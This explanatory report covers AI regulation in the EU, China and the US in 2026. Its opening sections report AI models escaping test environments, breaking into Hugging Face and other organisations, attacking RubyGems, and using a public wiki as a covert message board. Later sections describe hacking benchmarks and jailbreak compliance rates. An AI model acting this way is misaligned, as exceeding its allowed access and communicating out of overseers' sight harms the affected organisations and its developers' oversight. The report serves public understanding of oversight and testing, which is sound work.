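Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Cornelißen could not establish whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among those questioned in August.

### OpenAI and Anthropic under scrutiny

OpenAI and Anthropic soon faced formal questioning. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

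More incidents emerged in September. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. On 11 September researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of free software, in May. The same day Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said, "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

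The Commission then demanded information from both companies, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Reports of the questions continued into November. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) says the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

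*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Opening proceedings would not mean that it had found a breach.

### Whether the act covers a model that escapes from a test

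Any case against the companies will have to deal with Article 2(8) of the act, which excludes research, testing and development on a model before its provider puts it on the market (marked-up text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research or prototyping before release. Both companies' incidents took place during tests, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the act covers them.

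One of the Commission's possible answers depends on timing. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models that attacked Hugging Face included Sol, which OpenAI had offered to approved customers in June. If OpenAI had also put Sol on the EU market before the attack, the exemption for testing before release would not cover it. The exemption would better protect OpenAI for any model still unreleased.

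Another answer is that providers must assess risk throughout the life of a systemic-risk model. The guidelines state this, and the act requires notification before training has finished, which would make little sense if the Commission had no role before release. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". This exception is probably the weakest of the three answers, because in the act the phrase means planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. The attack did reach another company's live systems, but OpenAI didn't plan it.

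Even if the act applies, OpenAI could argue that the Commission may not punish conduct from before 2 August. The duties already applied in July, but the power to fine began only on 2 August, and EU law forbids a heavier penalty than the one in force when an offence took place. The Commission could avoid this argument by focusing on what each company failed to fix after that date, or on any misleading answers the company has given since.

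### Who can complain to the AI Office

The Commission also wants information from people other than the providers. Yicai, a Chinese business outlet, describes three channels that opened alongside the new powers. Anyone can report a suspected breach within the AI Office's responsibility. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain about its provider, for example if the documentation is not detailed enough to use. Staff and others who work with a provider can report confidentially through a whistleblower tool.

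The whistleblower tool could be the most valuable of these, since few people outside a laboratory would notice an agent misbehaving in a test. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. But most employees of the leading developers work in the United States, where that protection is unlikely to help them if they lose their jobs.

Stan reported on 28 July that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Three days later, McNeil (2026) put the new team at 38 in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*. Either way, the unit has about one person for each company that received questions in August.

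### Cost and delayed releases

Companies complain mainly that the duties cost too much and make Europe less attractive. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to suspend much of the act for two years. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law.

The heaviest duties fall on companies that can spend tens of millions of euros on a single training run. Those companies already have strong reasons to test their models and protect the weights. Mistral signed the code within weeks of asking for a pause, which suggests that it found the details acceptable. There is little public evidence on the actual cost, but the burden is probably heaviest for small providers, because a lawyer or a representative takes a larger share of their revenue.

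There is firmer evidence that companies sometimes keep products out of Europe. In 2024, Meta withheld its image-processing Llama models from the EU, and Apple postponed AI features for European iPhones. But Meta's dispute was mostly about data protection, and Apple blamed competition law. Both decisions came before the duties for general-purpose models applied, so they show how companies react to European regulation in general but are weak evidence of how they react to Articles 53 to 55.

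It is hard to tell whether those articles have delayed anything since. In September, the Commission declined to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU. The American order against Anthropic caused the best-known interruption for European users in 2026. Cornelißen still advises European companies to treat losing a model as a project risk and to make it easy to switch to another.

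### Capacity to check what providers report

Other critics think the EU enforces too little. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study by the Swiss group Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. The study recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, more than four times the size of the present evaluation unit. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, says the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want the EU to be able to verify details such as computing use and test results.

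The law reduces the problem somewhat by requiring providers to produce the evidence and punishing misleading answers. The Commission can also draw on a scientific panel and hire outside experts. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety. By 10 September, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

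Because the Commission alone supervises the models, it also doesn't have to wait for a slow national authority before pursuing a case against a provider such as OpenAI. Delays by member states do affect the rest of the act. According to Yicai, by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission about the single contact point they were supposed to have set up by the previous August.

The record so far partly supports both sides. The AI Office sent its first letters three weeks after it gained its powers, which is quick for a regulator. More than three months later, it had not opened a formal case or ordered a corrective measure. The Commission has been slow in comparable cases. It opened proceedings against the social network X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. AI developers release several generations of models in that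 time, so a fine after a similar delay would concern a model that few people still used. Binding commitments could take effect much sooner.

### Learning about incidents from company blogs

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a corporate blog post", according to Yicai. If so, incident reporting failed in one of the first cases where it mattered.

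OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the act, according to Euractiv, but it is unclear whether officials heard about it before the public did. The timing is also unclear for the Graz wiki incident. On 7 September, two days after OpenAI's public statement, the Commission confirmed that the company had filed an incident report, but Regnier refused to say when it had arrived. Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks.

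Part of the difficulty may be the act's definition of "serious incidents", which includes deaths, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in that a software company's staff quickly contain might not meet this definition. The code is clearer because it specifically covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives a provider five days to report them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code. Companies that did not sign have more room to argue that they did not have to report a similar break-in.

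The RubyGems attack would be a good test of incident reporting. It took place in May, and outside researchers made it public in September. If OpenAI knew of the attack in May and told the Commission within days, the reporting system worked and only the public was not told. If OpenAI knew and did not report it, the Commission would have a clear example of undue delay. If OpenAI did not know, a stricter deadline would not have helped, because a company can only report what its own monitoring detects.

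## Chinese rules on data and on public AI services

In China, a company has to file its model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before it offers a chatbot to the public, whereas the European Commission mostly questions AI companies after they have released a model. China also controls the data used to build models. A company usually needs the CAC's approval before it sends important data or large amounts of personal data abroad.

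### Important data and personal data

Two laws from 2021 set the main categories. The Data Security Law grades data by the harm that a leak or tampering could do. The State Council's 2024 regulations define *important data* as data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if unauthorized people obtained it.

That description could fit a great many databases, so ministries and local governments publish lists. The Beijing Municipal Government's list for the car industry includes commands that start or unlock a car remotely, serious undisclosed security flaws, and details of important customers. Since March 2024, a company hasn't had to treat data as important for export purposes unless an authority has listed it or told the company that it is important.

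Companies that handle important data must assess the risks every year and send the authorities a report. More detailed rules for these assessments took effect on 20 August 2026, according to Xinhua. If a company refuses to fix a problem, officials can order it to stop processing the data, according to the Yangtze Evening Post's *国家网信办等三部门联合公布《网络数据安全风险评估办法》* (2026). An AI developer that received such an order might have to abandon a training run.

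The Personal Information Protection Law covers information about anyone who can be identified, but not anonymised data. It has stricter rules for *sensitive* personal information, such as fingerprints, medical records, bank accounts, a person's movements, and anything about children under 14.

### Three ways to send data abroad

The CAC relaxed its rules on exporting data in March 2024. Before then, a company that held personal data on more than a million people needed a security assessment to send any of it abroad, as Freshfields notes. The limits now depend on how many people's data the company has sent since 1 January. The Japanese bank SMBC reproduces the new rules in a client newsletter, and the law firm CMS explains the middle tier in *China issues Measures for the Certification of the Cross-Border Transfer*.

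| Data sent abroad since 1 January | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| Important data, any amount | Security assessment |
| Personal data on 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive personal data on 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |
| Personal data on 100,000 to 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive personal data on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
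| Personal data on fewer than 100,000 people | None of these |

Rows that don't mention sensitive data exclude it from the count. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, normally need an assessment whatever the number. No company needs an assessment to send the personal details required for a hotel booking, a foreign purchase or an emergency. Free-trade zones can draw up their own lists of controlled data, and companies there may export anything not listed without these procedures.

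For a security assessment, the company first assesses the risks itself. It then submits its report, an application form and its contract with the foreign recipient, according to Linklaters' *China's strict border controls extended to data*. The CAC has 45 working days to decide after accepting the application, though it can extend this period, and its approval lasts three years. The standard contract is much less demanding, as the company only has to sign the CAC's own text with the recipient and file it with the provincial office within ten working days. Certification, in which an approved body checks how the company handles data, became fully available in January 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *China Data Privacy and Cybersecurity 2025 Year in Review* (2026).

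Ning, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *从资本出境到能力出境* that giving a foreign party access to a database in China may count as exporting data, even if no file is sent. They are lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, a Chinese firm, advising Chinese companies that invest abroad. They think the easiest risk to underestimate comes after a deal, when a foreign business keeps long-term remote access to systems in China. A Chinese investor could also trigger the data export rules before a deal by opening its records to a foreign partner that wants to vet it.

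China's draft technology catalogue treats remote use of a model more leniently than access to a database, probably because users can't copy a model's weights the way they can copy a database's contents.

### A carmaker's training data

Suppose a German carmaker wants to train an in-car assistant in Munich using data from its Chinese customers. Its Beijing subsidiary plans to send three sets of data in one year:

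- written transcripts of requests from 150,000 drivers;
- location histories for 12,000 of those drivers;
- street video from the cars' outside cameras.

The transcripts alone would need a standard contract or certification, provided the company removes sensitive details such as a driver's question about an illness. The location histories are sensitive and cover more than 10,000 people, so they require a security assessment. That assessment must also include the transcripts, because the CAC clarified in early 2026 that an assessment also covers personal data sent under a standard contract, according to MLex's *Chinese regulator clarifies integration of outbound data transfers regimes* (2026).

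The subsidiary could avoid the assessment by sending location histories for only 9,000 people. If it left out location histories and sent transcripts from 90,000 drivers, it wouldn't need the contract either. Under the Beijing list, each person counts once, so the subsidiary could include every request those drivers made all year. This suits developers of language models, who can get a lot of text from relatively few people.

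The video is harder to move because China's rules for car data classify footage from outside the car as "important data" if it shows faces or number plates, so moving even a small amount requires an assessment. Blurring the faces and plates may solve that problem, but China also restricts who may collect detailed geographical data.

Tesla encountered this difficulty. Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let the company send training video abroad, while the US government would not let it train in China. The two governments controlled different things, so complying with one did not satisfy the other. Tesla had instead used publicly available online videos of Chinese streets.

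American and European law also restrict data transfers to China. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has banned or restricted deals that would give Chinese buyers bulk data on Americans, such as health data on more than 10,000 people. Unlike China's personal-data law, the rule also covers anonymised data. EU law requires companies to make sure that data sent abroad stays adequately protected, however many people it covers. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because it had not shown that data transferred to China was adequately protected.

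### Filing a model before launch

China's main rules for chatbots are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not models that a company or university only develops or uses internally. A service needs a security assessment and a filing if it has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", a phrase that officials can apply to almost any public chatbot.

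"Filing" sounds like a formality, but it works much like a licence, because a company isn't supposed to launch until the authorities have accepted the file. The company applies to the provincial internet regulator. Its application includes:

- a report on its own safety tests, with the questions it used;
- the rules its staff follow when they label training data;
- a list of the keywords it blocks;
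- the terms of service for users.

Officials also try the model themselves. The provincial office sends the application to the CAC, which makes the final decision and publishes the service's name and filing number. The process usually takes several months.

A business that simply connects its app to a filed model registers with the local office, which involves less work. Either way, the app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

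| | End of 2025 | 31 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services filed with the CAC | 748 | 1,245 |
| Apps registered with local offices | 435 | 955 |

The earlier figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, already more than the 446 in all of 2025. About a quarter of the total are in Beijing, which had 325 by late October, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The filing system has not prevented a large domestic market. The number of companies it discourages is harder to know, because the CAC doesn't publish how many applications it has rejected or left waiting.

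Many AI products probably never go through the process. The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules in the first stage of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI. That is more than six times the number of services and apps on the two registers. Some of these products may have been minor tools that didn't need to file, or registered apps that broke a different rule, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how many operate outside the system.

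### Tests of training data and answers

The company's safety tests follow a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English translation in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard is formally a recommendation, but Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance company, points out that it becomes binding in practice when the CAC relies on it.

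| Test | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

Tech Jacks Solutions gives most of these figures. The 96 percent pass rate and the last test appear in the 2024 document on which the standard builds. Under that document, training data is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks, according to the English text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, titled *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The risks include inciting people to overthrow the state, discrimination, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement.

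The last test prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses every political question. The questions a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. The answers must also be acceptable, so developers have to train a model on what to say about these subjects as well as when to refuse.

Because the tests use small samples, a model can pass by chance even if its long-run performance does not meet the required percentages. In the refusal test, a model may wrongly answer up to 15 of the 300 questions. A model that refuses only 93 percent of such questions in the long run would answer 21 on average, but by chance it would answer 15 or fewer about one time in ten. A company that can retest with new samples would eventually pass without improving the model.

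The hand check of training data has a different weakness. If one document in 100,000 contains instructions for an attack, a sample of 4,000 has only about a 4 percent chance of including one, though at that rate a collection of a billion documents would contain 10,000. The software check covers far more text, but it finds only what its keywords and classifiers can detect.

CSET also questions how strictly the authorities can enforce the more demanding parts of the standard, given that Chinese developers compete fiercely and release new models quickly. One of those parts requires developers to keep copyrighted works out of their training data unless they have explicit permission, and few leading developers anywhere could easily prove that they comply.

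### Labels on AI-generated content

Since September 2025, AI services in China have had to label the content they generate in two ways. One label is visible or audible, such as a line of text on an image or a spoken notice in an audio clip. The other is in the file's metadata and identifies the content as AI-generated and names the service that produced it.

Social media platforms have to check uploaded files for the hidden label. If they find it, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If the label is missing but the user declares that AI made the content, they mark it as possibly AI-generated. If they detect only traces of AI, they mark the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

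A user can ask a service for a file without the visible label, but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months. Chinese law forbids people to remove labels maliciously. Metadata is still easy to lose, since a screenshot creates a new file without it. The system therefore works better against people who share AI images carelessly than against deliberate fraud.

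The EU's AI Act also requires AI services to mark their output in a form that software can detect. China goes further by making platforms check for the marks and by linking each file to a service that the authorities already know.

### Why American models are missing from mainland China

People in mainland China can't officially use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Chinese rules and the American developers' own decisions each prevent this.

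In China, a public AI service needs a filing, and its answers must meet the content rules. A foreign company would also need a telecommunications licence or a local partner to run the service from servers in China. If the company served Chinese users from abroad, the CAC could have the service blocked under the 2023 measures. China's internet filters already block ChatGPT. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not known to have completed a filing for any model.

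The developers have also chosen not to offer their models in China. OpenAI has never offered its services in mainland China, and Anthropic excludes even the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so lifting the Chinese rules would not bring their models to China. If the developers changed their minds, they would still have to train their models to give answers that Chinese officials accept, which would be hard to defend to customers and politicians at home.

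The 2023 measures don't cover tools that a company uses only internally. In July 2024, OpenAI was cutting off its own direct connections from China, but Microsoft said that eligible companies there could still use OpenAI models on Microsoft's servers abroad. For those companies, access depended more on which American supplier they used than on the Chinese filing rules.

Apple's experience comes closest to showing the effect of the Chinese rules alone, because Apple wanted to enter the market. It released Apple Intelligence elsewhere in October 2024. In China it had to work with Alibaba and Baidu, and it received its first clearance only in July 2026 (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*).

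Apple then needed another permit from the industry ministry to put Alibaba's models on its phones. According to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026), the first version will include tools such as photo editing but not the AI version of Siri, and text generation will be limited. China Daily's *Apple AI to intensify competition* (2026) confirmed the December launch.

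The formal requirements do not fully explain a delay of more than two years. In June 2025, the Financial Times reported that the CAC was holding up Apple and Alibaba's application because of the trade dispute with the United States. If so, the filing system gave Beijing a way to pressure an American company without announcing a sanction.

### From interim measures to an AI law

China has built its AI rules one technology at a time. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide by lawyers at the firm Han Kun (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), traces them from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to synthetic media in 2023 and human-like chatbots in 2026. Ministries can write such rules quickly. The CAC proposed the generative AI measures in April 2023, and they took effect four months later. It published draft rules on human-like chatbots in December 2025, and the final version took effect in July 2026.

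The CAC can also soften its rules quickly. Its April 2023 draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which is impossible for text drawn from the whole internet. The final version instead called for effective steps to improve the data's quality, and added the exemption for research and internal use.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure while strengthening ethical rules and risk monitoring, but it gives AI companies no specific new duties. The higher penalties matter more to these companies. The maximum fine for the most serious violations, including failures to stop banned content from spreading, is now 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). The authorities can also close an app, which would cost a large company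 far more than the fine.

China still has no general AI law, and the government has not published a draft or a date for one. Its wording has become firmer over 2026, however. In March, the justice minister promised only to speed up research on legislation. By July, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, was talking about speeding up the AI law itself, according to now Finance's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業*. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the commission, said that the government would speed up "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that the government also plans laws on data, computing power and algorithms, as well as safety standards for every stage of an AI system's life.

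Chinese scholars have written drafts of their own. In 2023, a group led by Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposed a "negative list" of AI whose developers would need a permit, while other developers would only have to file. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law led another draft in 2024, with extra duties for "critical" AI. Caixin also mentions a draft from Zhejiang University in October 2026. Zhou's approach would narrow official discretion most, because a company could look up whether it needed permission. The benefit would depend on how often the government changed the list.

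### Early knowledge, at a price

The filing system shows Chinese officials which public AI services exist, who runs them and which model each app uses, information that their American and European counterparts often lack. If a model starts producing dangerous answers, Chinese officials can trace the apps that depend on it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, argued in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) that officials reuse tools such as the algorithm registry from one rule to the next and gain expertise as they go.

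This knowledge is mostly about content. The required tests reveal little about whether a model could help build a weapon or escape human control, which must be tested in other ways. Filing also comes too late to show what a developer does with an unreleased model, and the exemption for internal use means some models may never appear on the register.

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the rules offer the Chinese public little protection and mainly signal to companies that the state supports growth. She warns that this leniency could make regulation come too late to prevent dangerous accidents. The rapid rise in filings fits her argument, although the number of products caught in the 2026 campaign suggests that officials do intervene over content.

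Censorship is the clearest drawback of these rules. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* notes that some of the listed risks, such as bias and leaks of personal data, are common concerns internationally, while the guidance on Chinese politics and history reflects the country's tight control of the internet. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models refused to answer more often, and the answers they gave were shorter and more often inaccurate.

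Their comparison cannot show how much of this comes from the filing rules, because Chinese models also learn from an internet that officials have censored for decades. The effect also reaches foreign users, because developers publish many of the same models abroad. If the weights are open, those users can partly remedy it by retraining the model. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China.

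Outside researchers can do less about the secrecy of the process. The public register lists services and filing numbers but not test results, so neither Chinese nor foreign scholars can use it to check whether filed models are safer than others. The data rules can also hinder research. A foreign university can receive ordinary survey data on 90,000 Chinese people without a standard contract, but it needs such a contract or certification to receive the medical records of even 500 patients. Its Chinese partner may decide the project isn't worth the risk.

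## Government testing of the most capable models

Chinese officials check a public chatbot's answers before it launches, but finding out whether a model can break into a network or help make a biological weapon requires different tests. In the United States, developers can volunteer their strongest models for secret government tests before release. The EU requires developers to test their own models and can also test them itself. Chinese institutes have published detailed studies of the same dangers, but developers don't have to act on the findings.

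| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | Closed models above a classified threshold, if the developer agrees | Models with systemic risk | Models that research institutes choose |
| Who tests | The National Security Agency and other agencies | The developer and outside evaluators; the Commission if it wishes | Research institutes and developers |
| When | Up to 30 days before selected partners get the model | Before release and afterwards | Mostly after release |
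| Access | A nearly finished model in a secure environment | API, source code or other technical means | Downloaded weights or an ordinary API |
| Risks | Mainly cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | Much the same as in the EU |
| Who sees the results | Agencies and, "as appropriate", developers | The Commission; sometimes the public, in summary | Readers of the published studies |
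| What can follow | Early access for selected partners | Orders to reduce risks, withdrawal, fines | Nothing automatic |

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps attackers as well as defenders. If banks, hospitals and utilities can use it a few weeks before everyone else, they can repair their systems first.

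The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials until 1 August to develop classified tests of hacking ability and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models reach it. Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers, which works like this:

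1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is covered.
2. If so, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who then get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. An earlier outline gave the government 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

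This part of the order cannot be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That gives developers limited protection, because it restricts only what officials can do under this part of the order, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department could therefore still use export law against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court.

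The order covers models based only on their hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was exceptionally good at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about models on federal computers would also give hackers a new target. On 5 June, Trump separately told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA may therefore want to use the hacking abilities it is assessing.

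### A secret framework

Officials finished the framework on time. According to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026), they presented it at the White House on 4 August to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The government decided not to publish it. The executive order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out.

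Public knowledge of the framework comes mostly from leaks. It reportedly applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but one of Nolan's sources said it doesn't clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees are allowed only limited use of it. That restriction could matter because companies use unreleased models internally, and one of OpenAI's unreleased models was involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

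Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Their developers avoid a delay, but some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. This would also exclude the Chinese models that most worry US officials, although a voluntary American framework could hardly have made Moonshot or DeepSeek take part.

In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, Semafor reported. The non-profit Protect Democracy had already sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, despite a September agreement with the group, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

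Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of records that came with the refusal. One record is the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order from May, which the government gave as its record of the framework's legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. Officials took the names from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted.

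The earliest of those messages is from 25 June, the day before OpenAI announced that only about 20 approved organisations could use GPT-5.6. Officials were therefore clearing customers more than a month before they finished the framework.

### Does voluntary review amount to licensing?

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes it in nearly the same words. Allen (2026), writing for Protect Democracy in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get them, without authority from Congress.

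The argument depends on what would happen to a developer that refused. In June the Commerce Department showed that it could make a company withdraw a model overnight, and in July the head of BIS reminded developers of that power. TechTarget questions whether review is voluntary for companies that sell to federal agencies, since they may also worry about their contracts. A developer that hands over its customer list and waits to hear who may have the model is in much the same position as a licence applicant, but without the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide.

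PBS reported in June that the White House had responded to such concerns by saying it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models" because doing so would harm free speech and innovation. Washington Technology concluded from the short review and the ban on licensing that officials wanted to see what advanced models could do without having to approve them. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the Commerce Department's standards institute access to major models before and after release. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction but worried that it was vague about how models would be chosen.

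Officials sent developers 28 messages about who gets early access, which is good evidence that they control that access. The evidence that they control release itself is weaker. No developer is known to have been refused permission to release a model under the framework, and none is known to have released a covered model against officials' wishes. But after what happened to Anthropic, few companies would want to be the first to do so.

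The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put oversight of the most advanced models in a federal framework under civilian leadership. Lori Trahan, a House sponsor, argues that this work belongs in an agency that people can see and question. The White House has instead continued to rely on cooperation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on 29 September the White House announced another executive order and a voluntary accord with industry, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

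### The Commerce Department's testing centre

CAISI, the department's testing centre, used to publish its findings, which could help people choose between models. In September 2025, for example, it reported that DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the study.

The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In April, its director lost the job within days of starting, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

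The US AI testing agency still has a role in testing models under the framework. In October the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

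Some observers think the move could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that displease the technology industry. The Associated Press compares the centre to the US road safety agency, which publishes its crash-test data. Outsiders could judge the centre's independence much more easily if it published its results again.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

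The centre's best-known recent publication is a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published their assessment on 23 July. They used two main tests (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

The first was ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, beginning with simple steps such as reproducing a crash. In the last step, it has to run code of its choice on the target, which would let an attacker take control.

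The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: ran code of its choice | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones: average step reached | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
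| The Last Ones: complete attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 was still the strongest open-weight model the testers had tried. It scored 32 percent overall on ExploitBench because it completed many of the intermediate steps. GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models, scored 24 percent and reached step 11 of the network attack on average.

The testers also compared the models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points lower has odds of 1 to 10, or about a 9 percent chance. Kimi K3's position on this scale is less certain than the others' because it comes from ExploitBench alone. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited what the testers could run.

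The network test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Nobody was defending the network, setting off an alarm carried no penalty, and the designers had deliberately left a route through it. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. A model with a 30 percent chance of completing the attack on each attempt would succeed at most once in about 15 percent of such tests.

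Other features of the assessment's design could make Kimi K3 look less dangerous than it is. The assessment tested the American models without the safeguards that customers face, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An ordinary criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model. An attacker can also train open weights further for hacking, and the assessment did not measure how much that would help.

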